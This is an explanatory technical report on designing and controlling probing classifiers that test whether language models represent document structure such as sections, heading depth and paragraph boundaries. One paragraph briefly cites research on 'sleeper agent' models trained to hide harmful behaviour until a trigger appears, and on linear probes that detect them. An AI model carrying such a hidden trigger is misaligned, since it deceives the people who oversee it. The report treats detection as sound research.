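# Probing classifiers for document structure in language models: design, controls and pitfalls

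## What is a probing classifier, and what counts as document structure?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier or regression that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts some property of the text the model is processing. The activations are long lists of unlabeled numbers, and a probe is one of the simplest ways to find out what information they hold. Researchers have probed for properties such as verb tense and the sentiment of reviews. This report covers probes for document structure, meaning which section a paragraph belongs to, how deeply a heading is nested, and where a line or paragraph ends. People can see most of this structure on a printed page, but a language model receives only a string of text, so how much of the structure it recovers is an open question.

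### Hidden states and the basic probe

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an embedding) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design used by most current language models, each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each token's vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes both parts as adding their output to a running total, so the vector after layer 10 is the original embedding plus everything the ten layers have added. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. Only attention moves information between tokens, so if the hidden state of a paragraph's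 last word contains something about the wording of a heading three pages earlier, attention must have carried it there.

To build a probe, a researcher freezes the model, so that nothing in the experiment can alter its weights, and runs labelled documents through it. Say the labels are section heading, subsection heading and paragraph. From one chosen layer the researcher collects a hidden state *h* for each element of each document, and fits the following function to the labels:

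softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

The matrix *W* has one row per label and *b* has one number per label, so *Wh* + *b* gives a score for each label, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts only *W* and *b* to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers and three labels, the probe has 12,291 parameters, compared with billions in the model. The fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. For a numerical property, such as a character count, linear regression replaces the softmax. Researchers then test the probe on documents not used to fit it.

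A property is decodable if some probe predicts it well on held-out documents. The term is deliberately weak. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, writes the score as a function of the probe, the model, the data that trained the model and the data that trained the probe. Changing only the labels can change the result. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified the discs as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the labels became "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy at the fourth layer reached 99%.

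A linear probe measures how accessible a property is in the hidden states, meaning how much of it a weighted sum can pick out. A high score does not mean that the model has added information, since whatever the full set of hidden states contains about a document's structure was already in the input. Processing can, however, change how easy that information is to extract. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with the same picture as raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture would help someone who had to recognise the lion and run.

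### Where probing came from

Belinkov traces the first probing studies to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio, who worked on image classifiers. They fitted a linear classifier to each of many layers and compared these probes to thermometers, which measure temperature at many places without affecting it. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer measured. Alain and Bengio also probed a network for handwritten digits before training it. Its random layers already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, an early sign that a good score need not reflect anything the network has learned.

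Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, standardised the method for sentences. They wrote ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and equal numbers of every label, and ran them on vectors that summarise a whole sentence. The tasks ranged from predicting a sentence's length to predicting the depth of its syntax tree. The tree-depth task is a close precursor of probes for heading depth. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, so a probe could do well on this task by estimating length. Conneau and colleagues chose their sentences to remove that correlation.

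By the time of Belinkov's review, probing had drawn many objections. The main one was that the probe is trained separately from the model, so it can find information in the hidden states that the model never uses. Probing is still common, but for narrower purposes. Barez and colleagues count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks, and recommend them for comparing layers, auditing a model for sensitive information, detecting problems early and, above all, producing hypotheses that other methods then test. Their main example is a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. A simple linear detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance), although its fitting data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.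 Such a detector only needs the information to be present in the hidden states, whether or not the model uses it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a practical survey, adds that a fixed type of probe gives comparable scores across a whole model, which makes it an easy way to rank the parts that deserve closer study.

### Three senses of document structure

The word "structure" is ambiguous when applied to texts. *Document Structure in Long-Document Transformers* (Buchmann, Eichler and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three senses, drawing in part on *Document Structure* (Power, Scott and Bouayad-Agha, 2003).

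Abstract structure is the organisation of a text into sections, headings, paragraphs and lists. Power and colleagues distinguish it from appearance on the grounds that only a change of abstract structure can force a change of wording. Their example is a leaflet for a cold-sore cream called Elixir, in which one short paragraph names an ingredient, aliprosan, and the next begins with "It", meaning the cream. An editor can replace the paragraph indents with blank lines without changing any words. If the editor merges the paragraphs, however, "it" seems to refer to aliprosan and has to be replaced with the product's name.

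Rhetorical structure is how one passage explains, supports or contrasts with another. "The FDA approves Elixir although it contains gestodene" expresses a concession in one sentence. A writer could make the same concession in two paragraphs, the second beginning with "However". This would change the abstract structure but not the rhetorical relation, so labels for one can't be used as labels for the other. Rhetorical structure is also marked less often in the text, and people usually have to annotate it by hand.

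Visual structure covers typesetting, such as font size, spacing, line width and the placement of cells in a table. Some of it leaves traces in plain text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails and court rulings. To place a break correctly, a model has to count the characters in the current line from tokens of varying length, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this well by the third line. A linear regression on the hidden states after its first layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, which means that it accounted for 98.5% of the variation. Despite this close linear fit, Gurnee and colleagues found that the count lies along a curve that twists through about six dimensions of the hidden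 states, rather than along a straight line.

Probes for sections and headings mainly target abstract structure, which can be conveniently described as a document tree. Each element is a node. In the version that Buchmann and colleagues use, each node has a type (article title, abstract, section title or paragraph), and separate kinds of link connect it to its parent and to the next element in reading order. The type indicates the element's function, and the parent links show its position in the hierarchy. Most labels that a probe might predict, such as depth or shared parentage, are simple to compute from the tree.

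### What linearisation leaves behind

Before a model can process a document, software has to turn the document's tree into a single string of tokens. This step, called linearisation, discards a lot of information, including font and position on the page. People typically infer a heading's rank from these cues, according to *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026). The paper's method starts from the output of ordinary document-recognition tools, which is a list of labelled phrases in reading order. The label "section header" covers titles, section headings and subsection headings alike. The list preserves the order and rough type of every element, but the nesting still has to be worked out.

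How much of a document's structure survives conversion depends on the output format. Markdown, a light notation common on the web, marks a heading's level with the number of hash signs before it. *Granite Docling V2* (2026), the technical report on a document-conversion model, notes that Markdown loses layout, element types and most table structure. HTML is wordier, and its tables take up many tokens. Plain text may keep a blank line between paragraphs, or it may keep no structure at all.

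Without delimiters, the order of the tokens does not determine the document's structure. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (2026) counts the possible divisions into paragraphs. A string of *n* tokens has *n* − 1 gaps, each of which may or may not be a boundary, so there are 2^(*n*−1) ways to divide it, or 512 for ten tokens. The wording makes most of these implausible, since paragraphs rarely begin in the middle of a clause and often begin with a change of topic. A model that recovers paragraphs from bare text has to rely on such clues.

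If delimiters such as hash signs remain in the string, a probe for heading depth may only detect how many there are. That count would be a shortcut, a surface cue that predicts the label even if the model doesn't represent the structure. Success is better evidence that the model represents heading depth if the researcher removes the hash signs, though an element's length and position in the string may still predict the label.

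The same losses affect the text from which models learn. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) traces them through large web corpora. C4, which a generation of models trained on, kept only lines that ended in terminal punctuation. Headings rarely do, so the filter removed them. The extraction tool for FineWeb, a later corpus, ran in a mode that drops heading markup but keeps list markup. The trend has since reversed because newer corpora include PDFs transcribed by vision-language models, which write out the markup again. A model that has rarely seen headings has had little chance to learn what they do, so its poor probing score for headings is little evidence about transformers in general.

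### Three claims that a probe might support

Suppose a probe predicts the structure of held-out documents well. One can draw three different conclusions from this, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the structure is decodable. Held-out accuracy is the right evidence for this, provided the researcher compares it with a baseline, such as the score from always guessing the most common label or from a classifier given only the length of each element. The researcher also has to rule out that the probe memorised its training examples. Control tasks, which use random labels, are meant for this.

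A stronger claim is that the model built the information from context, by relating an element to the rest of the document. Supporting this claim requires comparing the element's hidden states with and without that context. Buchmann and colleagues ran research papers through LED, a transformer for long documents, and then ran each element through alone, which they call the atomic control. The document hardly helped the probe tell sections, subsections and paragraphs apart (93.98% with it, 92.75% without), presumably because a heading is recognizable on its own. On a task about an element's position among those under the same parent, accuracy was 86.05% with the document and 65.53% without. Only the second result gives much support to the claim about context. Showing that the model's training also contributed requires a further comparison with a copy of the model whose weights are random.

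People usually care most about the claim that the model uses the structure, meaning that its output depends on it. Even a very high accuracy score can't establish this, because hidden states may contain what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing. The model also doesn't have to work out the structure from context to use it, since it could respond to a hash sign that needs no context to interpret. The evidence has to come from interventions, in which the researcher changes the hidden states while the model runs and watches the output. Gurnee and colleagues did this for line breaks. When they deleted the part of the hidden states that holds the character count (an ablation), the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they swapped in the average values for a different count, the model's prediction about whether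 to break the line changed.

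## How is a document turned into probe tasks?

Linearisation discards much of a document's structure, so the labels for a structural probe have to come from somewhere other than the linearised text. Buchmann and colleagues took theirs from 2,499 research papers on F1000Research, an open-science publishing platform, and turned each paper into examples for seven classification tasks. The same steps would work for most kinds of document, but several involve choices that can change the score.

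### From source file to document tree

The best labels come from markup written by an author or publisher. In the XML that journals typically use, each section element encloses its own subsections and paragraphs, so the file is already a tree. HTML and LaTeX usually mark only where a section starts, with a tag such as h2 or a command such as \subsection, and software has to infer the nesting. *Heading Hierarchy Reconstruction for Complex and Long Documents with Level-Wise Multimodal Memory* (2026), which rebuilds outlines from page images, attaches each heading at level *k* to the most recent heading at level *k* − 1, and each top-level heading to the root. The rule works only if no level is skipped, but web authors sometimes follow an h2 with an h4 because they like the smaller font. A researcher can promote the h4 or insert an empty h3 above it, and the choice changes the depth of that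 heading and everything under it. The choice of documents also limits which depths a probe can test. In the four collections that the paper compares, the average depth of the heading tree ranges from 2.04 to 4.15 levels.

PDF files are a poorer source, since most record little more than each character's position on the page. *NLPeer* (2022), a collection of papers with their peer reviews, used GROBID, a tool that infers the parts of a paper from its PDF. Any mistake such a tool makes becomes a wrong label, which lowers the language model's score.

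Using another language model to label the structure is even riskier. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) removed all headings from Wikipedia articles and computational linguistics papers and had Google's Gemma 4 divide the paragraphs into titled sections. Of the text chunks cut from Gemma's sections, 78.9% on Wikipedia and 75.8% on the papers exactly matched a chunk cut from the original sections. The rest aren't necessarily mistakes, since there is often more than one sensible way to divide a text. But a probe trained on Gemma's labels would partly measure how far the probed model agrees with Gemma.

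Even with good markup, the researcher has to decide what counts as an element. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* treats a delimited block of prose as a paragraph in two text corpora and a block between blank lines as a paragraph in Python code. These paragraphs average about 64 tokens in one text corpus and 132 in the other, and that difference could by itself make probing scores differ. Buchmann and colleagues did not count sentences as elements because sentence boundaries are often ambiguous in English. They also dropped figures and other non-textual elements, and papers longer than the 16,384 tokens that LED accepts.

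### Seven tasks from one tree

A small invented document shows how the labels work. Its title is the root of the tree, and an element's depth is the number of links between it and the root.

```
Title                      depth 0
├── Section 1              depth 1
│   └── Paragraph p1       depth 2
└── Section 2              depth 1
    └── Subsection 2.1     depth 2
        ├── Paragraph p2   depth 3
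        └── Paragraph p3   depth 3
```

Buchmann and colleagues define three tasks on single elements and four on pairs. The last column below gives the accuracy on their test set of a probe that always guesses the most common label.

| Task | Question | Labels | In the example | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node type | What kind of element is this? | section, subsection, paragraph | 2.1 is a subsection | 40% |
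| Position | Where does it come among its parent's children? | begin, inside, end | p2: begin; p3: end | 33% |
| Tree depth | How many links separate it from the root? | integer | p3: 3 | 39% |
| Sibling | Do the two elements share a parent? | yes, no | p2 and p3: yes; p1 and p2: no | 50% |
| Parent predecessor | Is the first element the parent of the second? | yes, no | 2.1 and p3: yes; Section 2 and p3: no | 50% |
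| Ancestor | Is the first element on the path from the second up to the root? | yes, no | Section 2 and p3: yes | 50% |
| Structural | How many links are on the shortest path between them? | integer | p1 and p3: 5 | 20% |

The path from p1 to p3 runs up through Section 1 to the title, then down through Section 2 and Subsection 2.1. There is also a formula for its length. If *c* is the deepest element that lies above both *a* and *b* (or is one of them), then

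length(*a*, *b*) = depth(*a*) + depth(*b*) − 2 × depth(*c*)

For p1 and p3, *c* is the title, and the path length is 2 + 3 − 0 = 5. For p2 and p3, it is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. Section 2 is p3's grandparent, and they are also two links apart, so path length alone does not determine whether two elements are siblings.

The paper's main table of tasks lists the position labels as "begin, inside, outside", but the appendix gives counts for begin, inside and end, with 3,180 examples of each in the test set. The appendix must be right, since every element in the task has a place among its parent's children and none can be outside. "Outside" is probably a slip, perhaps from a common scheme for tagging phrases with those three labels. The definition also doesn't cover an only child such as p1, which is both first and last. Anyone repeating the task has to choose a rule for such elements, and the simplest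 is to leave them out.

To make the node-type task harder, Buchmann and colleagues label any section heading deeper than level one a "subsection", so the task already includes a little of the depth task. Depth and path length vary less than their ranges suggest. Depths run from 1 to 5, but the training set has only one example each of depths 4 and 5, and only ten of its 44,392 path lengths exceed 6. In practice the depth task has three labels, and its results don't extend to a deeply nested legal code. The depth and path-length tasks also treat integers as separate classes, so if the correct answer is 5, a probe that predicts 4 gets no more credit than one that predicts 1.

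### Fixing the linearisation

To linearise the tree, the researcher must choose separators, decide whether to keep heading markers and order the elements. Markers give the probe an obvious shortcut. When Buchmann and colleagues prefixed each element with a token for its depth, accuracy on tree depth rose to 99.96%. The order of the text can also matter, even when the content stays the same.

Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* how much the way a table is written as text can matter. They wrote the same synthetic tables in two ways. Row-major text gives the column names once and then lists the table row by row, while column-major text lists it column by column, with each name beside its values. Three small language models had to find the row with a given value in one column and return that row's value in another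 column. Every table had 256 cells, but the shapes ranged from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns, with 300 tables of each shape.

Neither format was better overall. On the tallest tables, accuracy was 42.3 to 54.0 percentage points higher with row-major text, depending on the model. On the widest, it was 35.0 to 59.0 points higher with column-major text. The kind of error also depended on format and shape. On the widest tables in row-major text, one model chose a value from the correct row 69% of the time but from the correct column only 4% of the time. On the tallest tables in column-major text, it chose from the correct column 77% of the time and the correct row 7% of the time. An average over shapes would have hidden these differences. In a separate experiment with 16 shapes, the two formats differed by only 2.3 points overall. The position of the column names also affected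 accuracy, which fell from 36.4% to 6.0% on column-major text when Ma and colleagues moved the names from beside the columns to a single list at the top.

They attribute the pattern to locality, meaning that a model recovers a relation more reliably when the parts of the relation are close together in the string. A test without tables gave some support for this. One of the models had to find the value that two labelled groups shared, and with 16 values per group, its accuracy fell from 33% to 11% when the groups' records were interleaved instead of kept together.

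The study tested only the answers models gave. A model may represent a relation in its hidden states and still answer wrongly, so the study doesn't show that probing scores would vary as much. It is still a good reason not to trust a single format. If a probe detects whether two cells share a row, and all its examples are in row-major order, it may succeed only because the model represents which cells are close together. A probing study should therefore keep one format throughout an experiment, publish the exact template and, if possible, repeat the main result in another format.

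### Choosing a vector for each element

A language model has a hidden state for each token, so a paragraph may have hundreds of them. The usual solution is edge probing, which *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced for words and phrases within sentences. The probe receives only the hidden states inside the element, or inside both elements of a pair, so it can use information about the rest of the text only if the model has encoded it in those states.

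The probe also needs an input of fixed size, so the researcher has to pool the hidden states into one vector. Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, compared six ways of doing this for a span whose token vectors run from *e*ᵢ to *e*ⱼ:

- Average pooling takes the mean of all the vectors.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted mean, with weights softmax(*v* · *e*ₖ) and a learned vector *v*.
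- Max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension.
- Endpoint pooling joins the first and last vectors into [*e*ᵢ; *e*ⱼ].
- Diff-sum joins their sum and difference into [*e*ⱼ + *e*ᵢ; *e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ].
- Coherent pooling joins one part of the first vector, a different part of the last, and a single number, the dot product of two further parts.

Diff-sum and endpoint pooling make the same information accessible to a linear probe, because one is an invertible linear function of the other. Most other choices of pooling method matter. With frozen models, Toshniwal and colleagues found that the pooling method affected scores more than the choice of language model. Methods based on a span's two ends were best at identifying grammatical phrases, and methods that used the whole span were best at deciding whether two expressions referred to the same thing. Max pooling was the most reliable overall.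 On labelling phrases, average pooling scored more than 10 points of F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) below the best method, but the gap fell to less than half a point when the language model was fine-tuned. The larger gap is the relevant one here because probing rules out fine-tuning. All these spans lay within sentences, so the ranking could be different for paragraphs.

Buchmann and colleagues used endpoint pooling. LED's hidden states have 768 numbers, so each element becomes a vector of 1,536 numbers and each pair a vector of 3,072. Using the last token alone halves the vector size but can be fragile. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, compared sentences by the similarity of their vectors, without training a probe. Last-token vectors did well, but adding one random token to the end of each sentence sharply reduced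 their accuracy. A paragraph that ends in a citation or a stray footnote mark might cause similar trouble, although a trained probe may learn to ignore some of the noise.

The researcher should use the same method for training and testing. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) trained probes on last-token hidden states, then scored every token in a text and kept the highest score. In all six comparisons, this did worse than scoring only the last token, by up to 0.10 AUROC, probably because a direction fitted at the last token doesn't transfer well to other tokens. The paper did not test probes trained on all the tokens from the start, so the result is not evidence against them.

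Differences in pooling can also confuse comparisons between models. *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models* (Koto, Lau and Baldwin, 2021) tested how well seven models represent relations between sentences. The main results used the vector of a special token at the start of the input for BERT and ALBERT, and the average over each sentence for the other five models. Part of any difference between the two groups could come from the pooling, which is presumably why an appendix also reports averaged results for BERT and ALBERT.

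### What a left-to-right model can't know yet

The encoders in LED and LongT5 pass information in both directions, so a heading's hidden states can contain information about the text below it. In most current language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at position *k* depends only on tokens 1 to *k*.

Suppose two documents are identical up to and including the heading of Section 2, but one ends with that section and the other continues with a Section 3. The correct position label for Section 2 is "end" in the first document and "inside" in the second. A left-to-right model has the same hidden states at both headings, so no probe can label both correctly. Probing the last word of Section 2 instead doesn't solve the problem, because Section 3 still comes later. For the same reason, a probe at a heading can't reliably determine how many paragraphs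 are below it or whether it has any subsections. A probe may still do better than chance by guessing, because a section called "Conclusions" usually comes near the end.

Pair tasks are less affected. The hidden states of p3 can contain information about Section 2, which comes earlier, so a left-to-right model can in principle represent that Section 2 is p3's ancestor. But this information has to be in the later element's vector, and a probe that treats both elements the same way may miss it.

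The simplest way around this limit is to keep only labels that the preceding text determines, such as "begin" versus all other labels. A researcher can also take hidden states from later in the document, but these mix information about the element with information about the text after it.

A third option is to repeat the input. Springer and colleagues gave Mistral-7B each sentence twice and took vectors only from the second copy, whose tokens can attend to the whole of the first. To check that this worked, they wrote sentences with identical beginnings and different endings, and averaged the vectors over the beginnings alone. With a single copy, these averages would have been the same for every sentence, but in the second copy they were usually closer when the endings had similar meanings. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) applies the idea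 to labelling individual tokens, and argues that models need fine-tuning to benefit fully from further repetitions. A frozen model can't be fine-tuned, and even one repetition of a long document may exceed the context window. Also, because the model has already processed the document once, a good score wouldn't show that it tracks structure on a first pass.

### One layer or a mixture

The hidden states also differ from layer to layer. Koto and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of 12 layers, which gives a score for every layer. Buchmann and colleagues instead gave one probe a learned mixture of all the layers,

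*h* = γ (*s*₀*h*⁽⁰⁾ + *s*₁*h*⁽¹⁾ + … + *s*_L*h*⁽ᴸ⁾)

where *h*⁽⁰⁾ is the token embedding, the weights *s* come from a softmax and so sum to one, and γ sets the overall scale. Training adjusts the weights along with the probe. For a model with 12 layers this adds only 14 parameters, and it spares the researcher from having to guess the best layer. In Tenney and colleagues' experiments on BERT and GPT, a mixture beat the top layer joined to the embeddings by 1 to 3 points of F1 on average. They put this down to the most relevant information being in the middle layers. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) goes a step further and learns separate mixtures for the two members of a pair, since a probe may need different information from each. For a heading and a paragraph that seems likely.

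Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that the weights can be a misleading guide to where the model computes something. Alongside the mixture, they trained a series of probes, the first on the embeddings alone, the next on the embeddings and layer 1, and so on up to the 24th layer of BERT-large. The gain from adding a layer measures how many more examples the probe gets right. For many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixture put most of its weight on layers 9 to 20. They attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can predict from shallow cues. A high weight therefore means that a layer was useful to the probe in combination with the others, but the information may have been available in much earlier layers.

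A mixture of layers can also collapse onto a single layer. On LongT5, Buchmann and colleagues' probes put all their weight on the last layer. Researchers who plan to follow up with an intervention are probably better off training one probe per layer, because each score then corresponds to a specific layer whose hidden states they can change.

### Forms of probe

Buchmann and colleagues used a linear probe for all seven tasks. For a pair of elements with vectors *h*ⱼ and *h*ₖ, they joined the vectors end to end. The matrix *W* then splits into two blocks, and the scores are

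*W*₁*h*ⱼ + *W*₂*h*ₖ + *b*

Each element contributes separately, and no term in the formula depends on both, so the formula is a poor fit for the sibling task in particular.

A multilayer probe can use combinations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, define one with a single hidden layer as

softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*))

where *g* sets negative numbers to zero and *h* can be a single vector or a joined pair. A version with two hidden layers applies *g* and another matrix once more. The added flexibility also gives the probe more room to memorise.

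Between these lies the bilinear probe, which multiplies the two vectors together through a matrix *A*. Hewitt and Liang used it to find the word on which another word depends grammatically, and it adapts easily to finding an element's parent. Every other element *j* in the document gets the score

*h*ⱼᵀ*Ah*ₖ + *b*

as a candidate parent of element *k*, and a softmax over the candidates turns the scores into probabilities. For p3 the candidates would include the title, both sections and Subsection 2.1, and only the last is correct. This is a harder task than answering yes or no about one pair, and closer to what someone rebuilding the tree would need. With vectors of 768 numbers, *A* has 589,824 entries. Writing it as a product of two thin matrices limits its capacity. At rank 10, for instance, it needs only 15,360 parameters.

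The distance probe tests a more specific claim, that the whole tree is present in the geometry of the hidden states. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, devised it for grammatical trees, and suggested that it could test for other kinds of graph. The probe is a single matrix *B*, and the squared distance between two elements after applying it is

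*d*(*h*ⱼ, *h*ₖ)² = ‖*B*(*h*ⱼ − *h*ₖ)‖²

Training adjusts *B* to make this number match the path length in the tree for every pair. The loss is the absolute difference between the two, summed over all pairs in a sentence and divided by the square of the sentence's length in words, so that long sentences don't dominate. For documents, the length would be the number of elements. A companion probe matches the squared length ‖*Bh*‖² to an element's depth.

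Hewitt and Manning report that squared distances worked better than plain ones in practice. The example tree suggests why they are a natural choice. If each of its six links has its own direction, at right angles to the others, and each element sits at the sum of the unit steps that lead to it from the title, then p1 is two steps from the origin and p3 is three steps from the origin in other directions. The difference between them has five perpendicular components of length one, so by Pythagoras its squared length is 5, which is the path length. The squared length of p3's vector is 3, its depth. Plain distances would give √5 and √3.

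This construction needs a new dimension for every link, and a long paper may have hundreds of links, so a model would probably have to approximate it. For sentences, Hewitt and Manning found that giving *B* more than 64 or 128 rows didn't further improve recovery of the grammatical tree. Distance is the same in both directions, so the distance probe can't distinguish a parent from its child without the companion depth probe, and neither probe captures the order of siblings.

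### Balancing the labels and splitting the data

The example document has seven elements and therefore 21 pairs, of which only two are siblings (the two sections, and p2 with p3). A probe that always answered "not siblings" would be right 90% of the time. Buchmann and colleagues therefore discarded surplus examples within each document to make its label counts as equal as possible. Balancing within each document, rather than over the whole collection, also stops the probe from scoring higher by recognising which papers have many subsections. Some imbalance remains because not every document has every label.

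Even with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, the "no" examples can be too easy. Two random elements of a long paper are usually far apart, whereas siblings are often close, so a probe could do well by estimating distance in the text. Toshniwal and colleagues faced a similar problem when they tested whether a span of words was a grammatical phrase, so they matched each real phrase with a random span of the same length. Similarly, each sibling pair could be matched with a non-sibling pair of the same types and at a similar distance. In the example, p1 and p2 would make a good negative pair because they are consecutive paragraphs with different parents.

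The final step is to split the data, which should be done by document. Buchmann and colleagues used 60% of their data for training, 20% for development and 20% for testing. If a researcher shuffled individual elements before splitting, p2 might end up in the training set and p3 in the test set. The two paragraphs are about the same topic and their hidden states are probably similar, so a probe could get p3's depth right just from its resemblance to p2. The leak would be worse for pairs, because each element of the example appears in six of them. Different versions of a document also have to stay in the same set. *NLPeer* includes both the submitted and the revised version of its papers, which may share most of their text. Buchmann and colleagues avoided this problem by using only first versions.

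The document is also the right unit for error bars. The sibling test set has 15,998 pairs, but they come from only about 500 papers (a fifth of 2,499), and predictions for pairs from the same paper tend to be right or wrong together. Treating the pairs as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* resamples whole documents to compute confidence intervals for its attention measurements, and the same method works for probes.

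## What does a control task measure?

Balanced labels and a split by document remove some easy ways to get a high score, but a more basic problem is that the probe itself can learn. Hewitt and Liang point out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves all of the input. In the extreme case, the probe could recover the text from the hidden states and work out the structure by itself. We could then learn nothing from its accuracy about whether the language model represents structure.

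*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives an example from outside language. Kim and Kim probed PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts numerical series. Before any transformer layer runs, PatchTST uses a linear map to turn each run of 16 values into a vector. One task was to predict the quartile of the 16 values' variance from this vector, so guessing would score 25%. On four datasets, linear probes scored between 34% and 42%, while multilayer probes scored between 95% and 99%. Kim and Kim conclude that the multilayer probe could undo the linear map and calculate the variance directly.

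A probe can label words without calculating anything, by recognising the word behind a hidden state and looking up the label that word had in training. A probe for parts of speech could label many words correctly this way, since many words nearly always have the same tag. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise labels like this.

### Random labels that a probe can memorise

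A control task gives each distinct word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For example, if "run" is assigned the label "adjective", every "run" in the training and test sentences counts as an adjective, even where it is a noun or a verb. Hewitt and Liang drew the labels from the same 45 tags as the real task, in roughly the same proportions. Because the labels are arbitrary, knowledge of grammar doesn't help. The probe has to learn each word's label separately and recognise the word from its vector.

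In the second real task, the dependency task, the possible answers are positions in the sentence. Sentences vary in length, so a random position fixed for each word type wouldn't always exist. Hewitt and Liang instead randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

A perfect memoriser would still fail on words it had never seen. If *s* is the share of test words whose type occurred in training, and *c* is the accuracy of guessing, the highest score to expect on the control task is

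*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*

With 95% of test words familiar and a guessing accuracy of 10%, for instance, the ceiling is 95.5%. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

High selectivity means the probe learns the real labels much more easily than arbitrary labels for the same words. The control score depends on both how much the probe can store and how easily it can identify a word from the hidden state. A change in selectivity can therefore come from the probe or from the representation.

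### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran their experiments on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that used recurrent networks rather than a transformer. It is now of historical interest, but the results explain why the method caught on. They trained probes on the first of its two contextual layers with about 40,000 sentences of English. Each cell below gives real accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity, in that order. (Some selectivities differ by 0.1 from the subtraction, presumably because of rounding.)

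| Settings | Probe | Parts of speech | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Linear or bilinear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 |
| Default | One hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 |
| Default | Two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 |
| Dropout of 0.4 | Linear or bilinear | 97.1 / 67.3 / 29.8 | 90.4 / 73.7 / 16.7 |
| Dropout of 0.4 | One hidden layer | 97.5 / 93.4 / 4.1 | 93.8 / 93.1 / 0.7 |
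| Dropout of 0.4 | Two hidden layers | 97.4 / 94.1 / 3.4 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 1.3 |
| Chosen for selectivity | Linear or bilinear | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
| Chosen for selectivity | One hidden layer | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
| Chosen for selectivity | Two hidden layers | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

On parts of speech, the default linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer are almost equally accurate, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the control task, where the labels are arbitrary, they score 71.2% and 92.8%. The larger probe's extra 0.1 points on parts of speech could easily come from its greater ability to memorise, so they are poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. The linear probe can also memorise, since it got 71.2% of the arbitrary labels right.

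The larger probes have a real advantage in accuracy on dependencies, but with the default settings they do about as well on the control task as on the dependency task. The paper's text gives a selectivity of 16.7 for the default bilinear probe, but the results table lists 6.6 for that probe and 16.7 for the one with dropout. A later experiment with default settings gives 6.7, so the figure in the text must come from the wrong row of the table.

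Hewitt and Liang also compared the part-of-speech probes' mistakes. The probe with a hidden layer was better at telling nouns from adjectives, but it often tagged singular proper nouns as plural when they ended in "s", as in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They tentatively suggest that the larger probe could combine separate cues for proper nouns and plurals into a label that doesn't fit the word. If they are right, the error comes from the probe and not from ELMo.

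### Limiting what a probe can memorise

The default probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. Cutting this to 10 for the part-of-speech probes hardly changed their accuracy but made them much more selective. For dependencies, 50 units worked well. Restricting a linear probe's matrix to rank 10 had a similar effect, raising selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0.

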